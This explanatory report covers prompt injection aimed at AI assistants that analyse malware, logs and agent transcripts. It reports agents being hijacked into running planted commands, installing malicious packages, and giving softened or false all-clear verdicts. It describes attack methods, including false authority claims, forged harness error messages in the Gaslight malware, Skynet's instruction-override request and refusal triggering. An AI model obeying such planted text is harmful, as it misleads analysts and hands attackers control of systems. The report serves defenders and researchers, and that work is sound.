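# Using AI assistants safely to analyse malware, attack logs and other AI agents

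## What goes wrong when an AI assistant reads hostile material?

Security teams use large language models to examine suspicious programs, attack logs and untrusted code, and AI researchers use them to review the records of AI systems that misbehaved. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. An *analysis assistant* is a language model, with or without tools, that a person uses to examine a *target*, which may be a file, a log, a code repository, a running machine or the record of another AI system.

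An attacker may have written part of the target, and may have expected a language model to read it. *Instruction-like text* is any passage that reads as a command, a system message or a request to the assistant. Much of it is innocent, or at least meant for someone else. For example, a shell script consists of commands, and a phishing email asks its victim to do something. *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which instruction-like text reaches a model through material that its user asked it to process.

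*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first stated the idea. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing into the chat window. Greshake and colleagues instead planted text in web pages and emails, and showed that it could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and their own test applications. They compared processing untrusted text with a model to running untrusted code, and already counted automated defences such as spam filters among the possible victims.

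### One context for everything

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a model as having no memory between calls and being able to request a tool but not run it. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Together, the model and harness make an *agent*, which pursues a task over many steps by calling tools.

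Suppose an analyst asks whether anyone broke into a web server last night. The harness writes out its rules for the assistant and a list of the available tools, then adds the analyst's question. Next it adds the log, which either the analyst pasted in or the model requested by calling a tool that reads files. The harness turns all of this into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models work with, and puts special markers where one message ends and the next begins. This sequence is the *context*, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. If that output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and submits the longer sequence to the model again.

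The markers rank messages by priority. In OpenAI's published format for its open gpt-oss models, every message has one of five roles, which take priority in a conflict in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A log returned by a tool therefore has the lowest priority, but the same log pasted into the analyst's question has the same priority as the analyst's own words because it is part of the user message.

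Models learn this ranking in training, when developers take a model that has learned to continue ordinary text and train it further on conversations with markers in them. No separate component enforces the ranking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers are part of that sequence, and a well-trained model usually takes them into account when predicting what comes next.

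### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL where a name should go, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with gaps for the values, and the program sends the values separately. The database's parser, which works out which words are commands, never interprets a value as a command, whatever characters it contains.

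The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. The warning appeared in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of the centre's technical directors. David C points out that a language model has no parser to separate instructions from data and makes no internal distinction between them: "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to favour instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The post suggests treating a language model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on their behalf. It describes models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to work on limiting the damage.

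Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) are more hopeful in *Cybersecurity AI*. They compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets a stranger's text run as code in a visitor's browser, and expect years of dedicated work to bring it under control in the same way. Their four-layer defence stopped every attack in their tests. But David C counts cross-site scripting among the curable flaws because there, too, the software processes code and data differently. The tests also used known attacks, so they don't show whether the defence would stop a rephrased one.

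Measurements so far suggest that models are poor at separating instructions from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) devised a formal measure of this separation and found that none of the models they tested scored highly. Rewording the prompt and further training either made little difference or left the models less useful. Those models are now several generations old. A newer experiment also looks at what happens inside the model.

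In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles, including the model's private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell which markers surrounded a given token. Since the wording was the same in every class, the probe could learn only the trace that the markers leave. They ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, and it assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the entire conversation was inside user markers. In that last case, the probe assigned the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

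The pattern held for other roles. Across four open models, messages written by real users still registered as user text at 76 to 88% after the researchers had marked them as tool output. So the models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which an attacker fully controls, even though the harness inserts the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly.

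Ye and colleagues infer that when current models resist an injection, it is mostly because they recognise a familiar attack rather than because they recognise the text as data. That would explain why a new phrasing so often works. Their probes cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

### Four kinds of target

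How much an attacker can do with this weakness depends on when they can write into the target and whether they can see what happens next.

Some malware already contains text meant to influence AI tools. An attacker who puts such text in a fixed file, such as a malware sample or a saved copy of a repository, gets only one attempt because they can't react to the analysis. The analyst can run the same file through a second model, or strip out the comments and run it again.

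A log is different because the attacker can keep adding to it without any access to the system. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the fields that a stranger fills in simply by contacting a server: the requested address, the browser name sent with the request, the usernames tried at the login page, and the domain names looked up. The server records these fields by design, so the request that carries the attack can also carry text meant for whoever reviews the log. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes an attack that worked on Google's Gemini Cloud Assist until Google fixed the flaw. Researchers at the security company sent a request with planted text to a mock victim's cloud service. When the "victim" asked Gemini Cloud Assist to explain the log entry, the summary contained the researchers' phishing link.

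The third kind is the *transcript*, the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. It may contain text from several sources: the developers' instructions to the agent, the web pages and files the agent read (including injections aimed at that agent, which now reach a second model), and the agent's own writing, which may also mislead. Nearly all of it resembles one of the roles in the assistant's own context. In the gardening experiment, everything arrived as user text, yet the reasoning in it still registered as the model's own. This is close to what happens when a researcher pastes a transcript into a chat window. The risk is probably greatest when the assistant and the agent are the same model. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning in a model's characteristic style registered as reasoning at 79%, while the same arguments in a neutral style did so at 29%. They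 did not study assistants reviewing transcripts, so this is an extrapolation.

The owner of a live system can send harmless replies at first, watch what the assistant requests and choose the next reply accordingly. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, a test server answered a security agent's first request with ordinary technical details and put the planted text in the page that the agent fetched next. The agent mistook the text for a vulnerability it had discovered and prepared a command that would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, even though the harness had labelled the server's reply as data. The researchers intercepted the command, and the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Removing all the assistant's tools, the simplest precaution, is not possible with a live target because the assistant needs at least one tool to reach it.

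### Four outcomes from one log line

In an invented example, an attacker tries several hundred passwords on a company's web server overnight, and one of them works. Each request has a user-agent field, which normally contains the browser's name and version (the term is unrelated to AI agents). In one request, the attacker poses as the company's security team and writes in this field that the traffic is an approved test of attack tools, that the review is closed and that the sender's address should be added to the firewall's list of trusted addresses. In the morning, an analyst gives the log to an assistant.

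In *verdict steering*, an injection is meant to make the assistant report a false finding, such as that malware is harmless or that the log of a break-in shows an approved test. If it works, the answer is fluent and complete, and nothing in it prompts the analyst to check it.

The assistant may instead conclude that the review is over and stop, so it never examines the later lines, including the successful login. This is an *aborted analysis*, in which the work ends early or never yields a usable result. An attacker can also cause this in other ways, for instance by drawing the model into a long, pointless task. If the assistant presents its unfinished work as complete, the analyst still gets a false finding.

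The third possibility is that the model declines to continue, because the sentence mentions attack tools or looks like an injection. Tenable observed that Gemini sometimes refused to respond when it detected the patterns of an injection. In *refusal triggering*, an attacker exploits this caution by planting text that makes a model's safety rules stop the analysis. An attacker who only wants to gain time may want the model to notice the text. When the model refuses, the analyst at least knows that something went wrong.

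*Tool hijacking* is an injection that makes the assistant take an action the analyst did not want. For example, an assistant with a tool for changing firewall rules may add the attacker's address to the trusted list. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* reports a demonstration in which one coding agent ran a command that researchers had planted in a bug report. A second agent, Cursor, refused that command, but while reviewing a proposed code change it installed the researchers' software package, which ran their hidden code.

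A good assistant would instead report the break-in and quote the sentence as further evidence, since few innocent visitors would put a message to the security team in their browser's name.

Three of these failures correspond to threats that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023: manipulated content, loss of availability and intrusion. Refusal triggering would have come under loss of availability, but it deserves its own name because the model's safety training causes it, and a remedy has to start with that training.

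### Why isolation cannot prevent a wrong verdict

Tool hijacking is the outcome engineers can limit most firmly. According to David C, a hijacked assistant can do at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, so an assistant without a firewall tool cannot open the firewall. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent inside it can read, change or contact, reduces the possible damage further. Blocking *egress*, the network traffic leaving the analysis environment, also reduces it by preventing a hijacked assistant from sending out what it has read.

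Even when an AI assistant can't act on its own, a prompt injection can corrupt the verdict it gives the analyst. Pandey and Bhujang focused their study on this case. Their model could not run commands, call tools or alter records. It returned only a label, a summary or a recommendation, and the injections aimed to change that output. They call these decision attacks. A false all-clear can lead the analyst, using their own access, to delay the containment of an intrusion or keep an alert from the people who should see it.

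A false finding may also be hard to recognise. In the summaries that Pandey and Bhujang collected, a successful injection usually led the model to leave out the attack or describe it in milder terms, and seldom to state explicitly that the event was benign. A monitor that searched for suspicious all-clears would have missed nearly all of these omissions and milder descriptions. Someone has to compare the summary with the log, which takes some of the time that the assistant was supposed to save.

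The error can also outlast the case if the assistant has *persistent memory*, meaning anything it can write in one session and read in a later one. Greshake and colleagues gave a test application a simple store for notes. The model read planted text and, under its influence, saved part of it there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, when the planted text took effect again. An assistant with no network connection is vulnerable to the same attack as long as it can write notes.

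## What have attackers written for AI assistants to read?

Malware authors have long tried to make their programs hard to examine. They compress or encrypt the code, or have the program check for signs of an analyst's test machine before it does anything harmful. Many security teams now also extract the readable text from a suspicious file and submit it to a language model, which sorts the file, gives a verdict or explains a function to the analyst. Since 2025, some malware authors have added plain sentences for that model to read. Fetterman (2026) calls this AI-analysis evasion in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. He distinguishes it from older tricks such as encryption, which obstructs the tools that take a program apart, because it targets the language model.

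### The comment in FRUITSHELL

The earliest case in the survey is FRUITSHELL, from January 2025. This short script in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, opens a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's computer back to the attacker that lets the attacker run commands on that computer. The author disguised the connection code by splitting it across variables named after fruits, and added a two-line comment at the top addressed to language models. According to the comment, the script is harmless, only generates prime numbers up to 1,000 and needs no analysis. The script contains no code for generating primes.

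PowerShell skips comments, so the two lines matter only if a model reads them and either repeats the false description or skips the rest of the code. Fetterman notes that Google's threat intelligence group has reported real attackers using FRUITSHELL. This shows that they found the reverse shell useful, but not whether the comment ever misled a scanner.

Other authors copied the comment anyway. Talos found it, word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four actors in the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. None of these scripts is a variant of FRUITSHELL. Some are simple, while others belong to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

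The FRUITSHELL comment may have started out as teaching material. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to a named red-team instructor, who teaches people to test organisations' defences by attacking them with permission. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. That text is probably the FRUITSHELL comment, because Fetterman's link to the original script leads to a public GitHub repository.

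Pasting in two extra lines takes an attacker almost no effort and can't break the script, so even a very small chance of fooling a scanner is reason enough to do it. The copying therefore isn't evidence that the comment works.

### Skynet asks for an all-clear

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded an unfinished program to VirusTotal that contained a passage of English written for a language model. The program, known as Skynet, checked for test environments and included a client for Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. But some of its functions didn't work, and it printed information about the computer to the screen instead of sending it to the attacker, as finished malware normally would.

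The passage's author asks the model to forget its earlier instructions, then to act as a calculator on the next piece of code, and finally to confirm that it has understood by replying with a set phrase saying that it found no malware. The last request is the cleverest because the model can comply without judging the code. If it does, a program that searches the reply for a verdict would record the file as clean.

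The attempt failed when Check Point's *AI Evasion* tested it. The security company ran the file through its own analysis system, which connects a language model to reverse-engineering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. The model labelled the file malicious and added that it attempted a prompt injection. Check Point Research's technical report, *In the Wild* (2025), says more cautiously that the attack fails against "some LLMs", which leaves open how others would respond.

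Skynet's request to forget earlier instructions is about the best-known wording in prompt injection. If Ye and colleagues are right that current models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, this one was easy to resist, and its failure is weak evidence that models would resist less familiar ones. The malware's author may also not have tried very hard. Check Point Research could only speculate about the motive, and Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that the malware was far below the standard of a state-backed group.

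Check Point called this the first documented case of malware designed to persuade an AI tool to classify it as harmless. FRUITSHELL is older, but researchers connected it to this practice later.

### Planted text in software packages

Attackers have since planted similar text in packages, the bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public repositories. Packages are a natural target because companies increasingly use language models to check them before anyone installs them. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, a Japanese news report from September 2026, lists several cases. In a malicious package on PyPI, the main repository for Python, the security company Socket found forged system instructions placed before the harmful code. StepSecurity, which examined the same campaign, found a prompt that told the model to ignore the malicious code and report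 the package as clean. The aim was the same as Skynet's, but here the automated check may be the only one made before people install the package.

The main file of a package on npm, the equivalent repository for JavaScript, repeats one short, flattering phrase tens of thousands of times. The repetitions are meant to use up the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so that the malicious script further down goes effectively unread. Other attackers plant a code comment meant to trigger the model's safety rules, a technique that the security company ESET named GuardBreaker. ITmedia gives the purpose of each of these attempts but reports no case in which one worked.

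### Why macOS.Gaslight imitates the harness

The program in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) is much more serious malware than Skynet. It gives its operator a command line on the victim's Mac through Telegram, and it can steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and the analysis followed in June.

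The program does little to hinder conventional analysis, but it contains 3.5 kilobytes of text made up of 38 fake system messages. Some say that an access token has expired, that the system has killed processes for lack of memory or that the disk is full. Others report repeated failures, or warn of injection vulnerabilities and of problems found by static analysis (examining a program without running it). SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted an AI agent to abort its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

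The format of the messages matters as much as their content. When a harness submits a file to a model, it commonly marks where the file's contents begin and end, for example with a Markdown fence, a row of punctuation that sets off a block of code. Unlike the special markers that separate chat messages, these boundaries consist of ordinary characters that a programmer chose, so a file can contain them too. The Gaslight text includes a fence and a set of tags that resemble the ones a harness might use. A model that mistakes them for real boundaries may treat the file as finished and the messages that follow as coming from the harness.

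A false message about exhausted memory works differently from Skynet's attack. Skynet's author needed the model to obey a stranger over its user, which developers specifically train models to resist. The memory message doesn't require disobedience. If even an entirely loyal assistant believes its session is failing, it has good reason to stop and give the analyst whatever it has found so far, as a careful human colleague would.

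A rule against following instructions in the file therefore gives limited protection. The model could follow the rule and still act on a forged report, because a report of a full disk isn't an instruction. It also has trouble telling a real report from a forged one, because it has no separate view of the machine it runs on. When a token really does expire, the harness reports this in a message added to the model's context, and a convincing forgery arrives in the same context. The harness is better placed to tell the two apart, since it can check whether its token is still valid.

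The number of messages probably helps the attacker too. One error in the middle of a file looks out of place, but a long series of messages about different faults resembles a session that is gradually breaking down. SentinelLABS describes the aim as making the agent doubt its own session, hence the name. Ye and colleagues didn't test forged error messages, but their results are consistent with this, since the models they studied judged who was speaking largely by how the text sounded.

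The false warnings about injection could lead an assistant trained to be wary of injections to stop analysing the file. If so, better training against injection might make this part of the attack more effective.

The approach has drawbacks for the attacker. Gaslight's author had to guess the harness's formatting, and if the guess is poor, the messages look like part of the file. Anyone who reads the program's text will probably notice 38 system errors. An aborted analysis is also easier to notice than a false all-clear, as long as the software records it as unfinished.

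Nobody has shown that the Gaslight text works. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and does not report testing the injection on any model. It reports that none of the static engines on VirusTotal detected the sample at the time, but those engines look for known patterns in files, so that result doesn't show whether the messages can fool a language model. Some later descriptions leave out the lack of testing. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states as fact that the malware causes AI agents to misinterpret or abort their analysis and so enables data theft. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and nothing in SentinelLABS's analysis supports the claim.

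### The Talos survey and its 35% figure

Fetterman's survey, published on 8 October 2026, is the broadest count of such malware so far. It covers 84 distinct samples that Talos collected from January 2025 through July 2026. The samples belong to four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

Talos finds candidates with a toolkit called CAIRN. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the toolkit works only from metadata, such as text that other services have extracted from a file, behaviour they recorded in a sandbox and labels from antivirus products, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware. Up to 24 filters search this material for different signs of AI, and one looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

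The method is good for establishing that people write such text, but it can't show how common the practice is, because the 84 samples come without a count of all the malware from the same period. The samples also don't represent 84 attackers or 84 victims, since one author can produce many versions of a program. The filter may miss text that doesn't openly address an AI system, and Gaslight's false error messages could be an example. Neither Gaslight nor Skynet appears by name among the four families.

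The samples do show that the practice is no longer confined to prototypes and simple scripts. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), a Talos newsletter from the same day, reports that MANTLEMAZE contains planted text and also abuses vulnerable drivers, programs that run with deep access to the operating system, to switch off the security software on the victim's computer. The planted text is meant for a different stage of the attack, when someone has obtained a copy of the file and asks a model what it does.

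Cadieux also mentions template spraying, a technique attackers designed to trick specific language models. The name suggests that they put the message formats of several models into one file, hoping that one fits. If so, the technique is a crude way to deal with not knowing which system will read the file, a problem that Gaslight's author also faced.

Talos also tested these techniques, and Fetterman reports that the best of them steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The newsletter gives the same figure but leaves out the word "best", so the figure sounds like an average for all the techniques.

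The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. Neither the summary at the top of Fetterman's post nor the newsletter gives the models, the prompts or the number of runs. Seven successes in 20 runs would fit a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%, while 70 in 200 would narrow the range to between 29% and 42%. Picking out the best of several techniques also tends to overstate its success rate, because part of its lead is usually due to luck.

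Interpreting the 35% rate also requires knowing how often the models misjudged the same files without the planted text. If a model misjudged one in five of those, a rate of 35% would mean that the text added 15 percentage points. A bare model with a one-line prompt may also be much easier to steer than a commercial product, which typically combines a model with other checks. The 35% therefore suggests that the text can work on some models under some conditions, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular company's scanner will fail.

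Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it must be in plain language. Cadieux accordingly advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as a suspicious sign in any program. That would catch FRUITSHELL's comment, its nine copies and Skynet. It is less certain to catch Gaslight, whose messages mostly report faults and give no commands, or the npm package with its endless repetition. To catch those, defenders would need to look more broadly for text that doesn't belong in the file. This is fairly easy in a compiled program, where a paragraph of English about an AI session stands out, but harder in a code repository, where developers now routinely leave notes for AI coding tools.

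### Successes against real products

The case closest to a successful real-world attack used a note of this kind. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents are designed to look for files with this name and follow them. This one was disguised as ordinary engineering notes and contained instructions to install a malicious npm package and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. It then reproduced the attack on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

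This was tool hijacking, and the agents were not being used to analyse malware. But an analyst who opens an untrusted repository with a coding agent may expose the agent to the same kind of file. The confirmed successes against named products came from the company's own tests. Tenable's success also came from its own test, in which its researchers planted a phishing link in summaries written by Google's Gemini Cloud Assist.

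There is even less evidence that such text has helped malware evade analysis. The text makes the attackers' intentions plain, but the reports on FRUITSHELL, Skynet and Gaslight don't identify any commercial scanner that cleared a malicious file because of it. Reports of AI-related malware on victims' computers don't provide that evidence either. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found twelve samples from its collection on machines that its software protects, in organisations in three countries. But the collection covers any malware connected with AI, including ransomware that criminals partly wrote with a model's help and a booby-trapped AI application.

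The lack of known successes is only mildly reassuring, because when an injection succeeds, the file passes as harmless and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Failed injections are easier to discover, since the model may point them out, as it did with Skynet, and the company can then publish the finding. Security teams that keep their AI tools' past verdicts could check for successful injections by searching for planted text in the files those tools cleared.

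## How often does such text succeed in tests?

Unlike reports of real attacks, controlled experiments can show how often planted text works. Researchers know the right answer for every file or log entry, so they can count how often the text changes the model's answer. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation is due to the experiments using different models, tasks and definitions of success.

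### False context works better than orders

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each of three tasks. In each set, 120 entries recorded an attack, such as SQL injection, and the researchers planted text in one field of each attack entry. They then asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, depending on the task. The table shows how often each kind of planted text succeeded against a prompt with no defences.

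| Planted text | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to the model | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's format or of an analyst's notes | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers repeated the tests with three sets of defences, and the average success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with the strictest set. Direct orders did not produce a benign label under any of the four conditions, but they distorted up to 15% of summaries.

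The experiment has no run without planted text, so it doesn't directly show how often the model would have misjudged the same logs anyway. The disguised orders can serve as a substitute. They failed in every task, which means the model handled all those entries correctly, so the logs can't have been very difficult. Unless the disguised text itself made the model more suspicious, the planted text caused nearly all of the 68% and the 96%.

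The same contrast appears with malware and a stronger model in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which used 50 malicious Windows programs. Software extracted each program's readable text, its file details and the system functions it uses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, judged the programs from these extracts and called 35 of them malicious. The researchers then added text to a part of each file that never runs. None of the 35 verdicts changed to benign when the text contained direct orders to the model, but 30 changed when it presented the program as part of a legitimate security product.

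In both experiments, the model mostly ignored a stranger's orders but often accepted a stranger's factual claims. Ye and colleagues suggest that models resist the attacks they recognise. That would explain why the model ignored the orders, since developers have had years to train models against the best-known ones. It is harder to train a model not to accept a stranger's claims, because an assistant has to accept some of what it reads in a file to analyse it.

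A model without that training does much worse. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted text succeeded against a base model with no safety training in 87.3% of poisoned logs, 82.1% of malicious emails and 79.4% of malware samples. The paper's average of 80.4% also covers three other categories, including attacks that someone types directly into the chat window.

These figures are weak evidence about any assistant in use. Ali and colleagues don't name the base model, and few security teams would deploy a model without safety training. They also report 51,750 examples for both training and testing, without explaining whether these are the same examples. An overlap wouldn't affect the rates for the untrained model, but it would make the defence they compare with those rates look more effective than it is.

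Published rates can also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program to simulate an AI analyst and calibrated it to earlier research on prompt injection. The program predicted that direct orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but gpt-4o-mini labelled none of them benign.

### Summaries are easier to distort than labels

The success rate against the plain prompt, averaged over the four kinds of text, was 38% for summaries and 21% for each of the other two tasks. Writing a summary involves choosing what is important, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty. Planted text can affect each of these choices, and assigning a label involves far fewer of them.

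Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted successes. An attack on a label succeeded only if the model called a malicious entry benign, while an attack on a summary also succeeded if the summary left out the attack or made it sound less serious. If a summary had to call the entry benign explicitly, the 96% in the table would have been 0%. The broader rule is right for a security team, but it means the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The scoring may also be somewhat loose, since the one successful summary that the paper quotes does call the entry benign, which conflicts with the 0%.

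The kind of text that works best depends on the task. False authority was four times as effective as imitation at changing labels, but only about half as effective at changing summaries. This may be because a claim of authority gives the model an argument for a particular verdict, while imitated formatting changes which text the model treats as part of the log. The 96% result comes from the closest published test of the imitated formatting in the Gaslight malware, although Gaslight's author wanted to stop the analysis rather than soften it.

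With 120 malicious entries per condition, the margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in which entries the researchers generated. Changing the wording of the planted text or using a different model could move the result much further.

### Stronger models fail less completely

Choi and colleagues gave the same altered files to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither called any of the 35 files benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict milder than malicious, usually "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15. Many security teams work through their alerts in order of severity, so a milder verdict can delay a file's analysis even if nobody clears it.

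The counts of 25 and 15 probably overstate the effect. The researchers chose the 35 files because Gemini had rated the originals malicious, and they counted any milder verdict from the other models as a downgrade. But GPT-5.5 Pro hadn't rated all the originals malicious. The paper's confidence data include nine files that it rated suspicious both before and after the change, so as many as nine of its 25 downgrades may not have been downgrades at all. This problem doesn't affect the finding that neither model rated any file benign.

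Even when GPT-5.5 Pro still called a file malicious, the text lowered its stated confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model reports this figure itself, but an analyst would see it and might give the alert less attention.

Smaller models can fail every test. Ghidra is a free tool that reconstructs readable code from a compiled program, and GhidraMCP lets a language model operate it. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) used GhidraMCP with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They planted text in four short, harmless programs, and each time the agent described a different program from the one it was examining. For example, it described a program that printed a greeting as one that printed Fibonacci numbers. The same four files also misled GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

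Four successes show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) extended the test to 20 programs and reported success rates of 100% on Qwen3-8B and 65% (13 of 20) on GPT-OSS-120B. The 100% is a poor measure of Qwen3-8B's average resistance because the researchers had tuned the text against that model. The 65% is more informative because it shows how well the text worked on a model it wasn't tuned for.

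After a small change to the text's formatting, the attack still worked on 8 of the 20 programs with Qwen3-8B and on 10 with GPT-OSS-120B. Crawford and McClure suggest that the larger model is better at recognising variations of a format, which would help the attacker here. But with only 20 programs, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance, and so could the larger model's drop from 13 to 10 after the change.

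The larger model's reports contained clues to its errors. In the greeting example, GPT-OSS-120B found the greeting in the program's printed text but didn't account for it in its conclusion. In another case, it explained leftovers from the real program as reused old code. An analyst who compared the conclusion with the details might have caught both errors. The experiments used tiny, harmless programs, so they measured wrong descriptions but did not test whether real malware would escape notice.

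### Models are harder to mislead when they can see the code

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a large experiment that found almost no effect. Eight models reviewed 100 short pieces of code, each written with one security flaw and comments that falsely described the code as safe. Their detection rates changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points compared with the same code without comments, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but an effect as large as those in the log and malware experiments would have been obvious.

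Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested both in this experiment and in the malware experiment by Choi and colleagues, where it accepted 30 of 35 false identities. The results most likely differed because the model had different evidence. Thornton's comments stood next to the flawed code, so the model could compare the two. In the malware experiment, it received only an extract from each file, much of it text that an attacker can write freely. The extract included the names of suspicious functions but not the code that used them, and the planted text gave an innocent reason for each function.

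The malware results fit this explanation. Gemini called 40% of the files benign when the text merely suggested a harmless academic purpose, 51% when it described an authorised security test, and 83% when it described a security product that would need the suspicious functions to work. Choi and colleagues also tried 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for routers and other small devices. The security-product story suited these programs less well, and Gemini called only 16 of them benign.

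Planted text is only one way to make a model miss malicious code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that detection fell to 53% in the range where planted comments worked best. For files larger than 3 megabytes, it was only 12 to 18%, whatever the comments said, because the malicious lines were buried in ordinary library code. Researchers who tested large files without a comment-free comparison could have blamed the comments for failures that file size caused. Altering a file can also make conventional scanners miss it. Windows Defender detected 39 of Choi and colleagues' 50 original programs but missed ten of those 39 after they were altered, presumably because the added data disturbed the patterns it looks for.

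### A wrong verdict and an unwanted action are different risks

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested tool hijacking by measuring what models did, whereas the experiments so far measured what they concluded. Eight models acted as agents that could read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and error reports and tested each model on each one five times, for 160 trials per model. The harness recorded dangerous commands without running them.

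Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials. The rate was 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models were prompted only to report their findings, most rates fell to zero or nearly zero, but Llama's was still 30%.

Llama 3.3 70B was also tested in Thornton's experiment, where false comments had no significant effect on it. A model that keeps to its verdict when a comment contradicts the code may still carry out a command in a log. The two tests differ too much to say exactly why, but one possible reason is that repair agents ordinarily work with logs that recommend fixes. A security team therefore shouldn't take a good score on verdicts as evidence that it is safe to give the same model powerful tools.

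Shah included ten harmless logs for comparison. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with these logs, even without an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18% of trials with harmless logs and 15.6% of trials with planted commands. These rates give no sign that the attack made Claude more dangerous overall, although it sometimes issued the exact command the attacker wanted.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4% of the trials with planted text it issued some other command that the test classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands with the harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have changed its behaviour without getting it to obey. The test classified commands by simple text patterns, so some of these commands may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

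### What the results say about the models of late 2026

None of these experiments used a frontier model from the second half of 2026. The log experiment used one small model from 2024, and the attacks on the Ghidra agent used open models from 2025. The most alarming malware result comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a 2025 model. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each had a single run on 35 Windows files and 40 Linux files.

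The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models. A current model may do far better than gpt-4o-mini on the same logs, and the results for the two newest models suggest that models have improved. Those two gave no false all-clears, but the result doesn't show how they would cope with text written specifically for them, because the planted text was the same for every file and the researchers had developed the cover story using Gemini.

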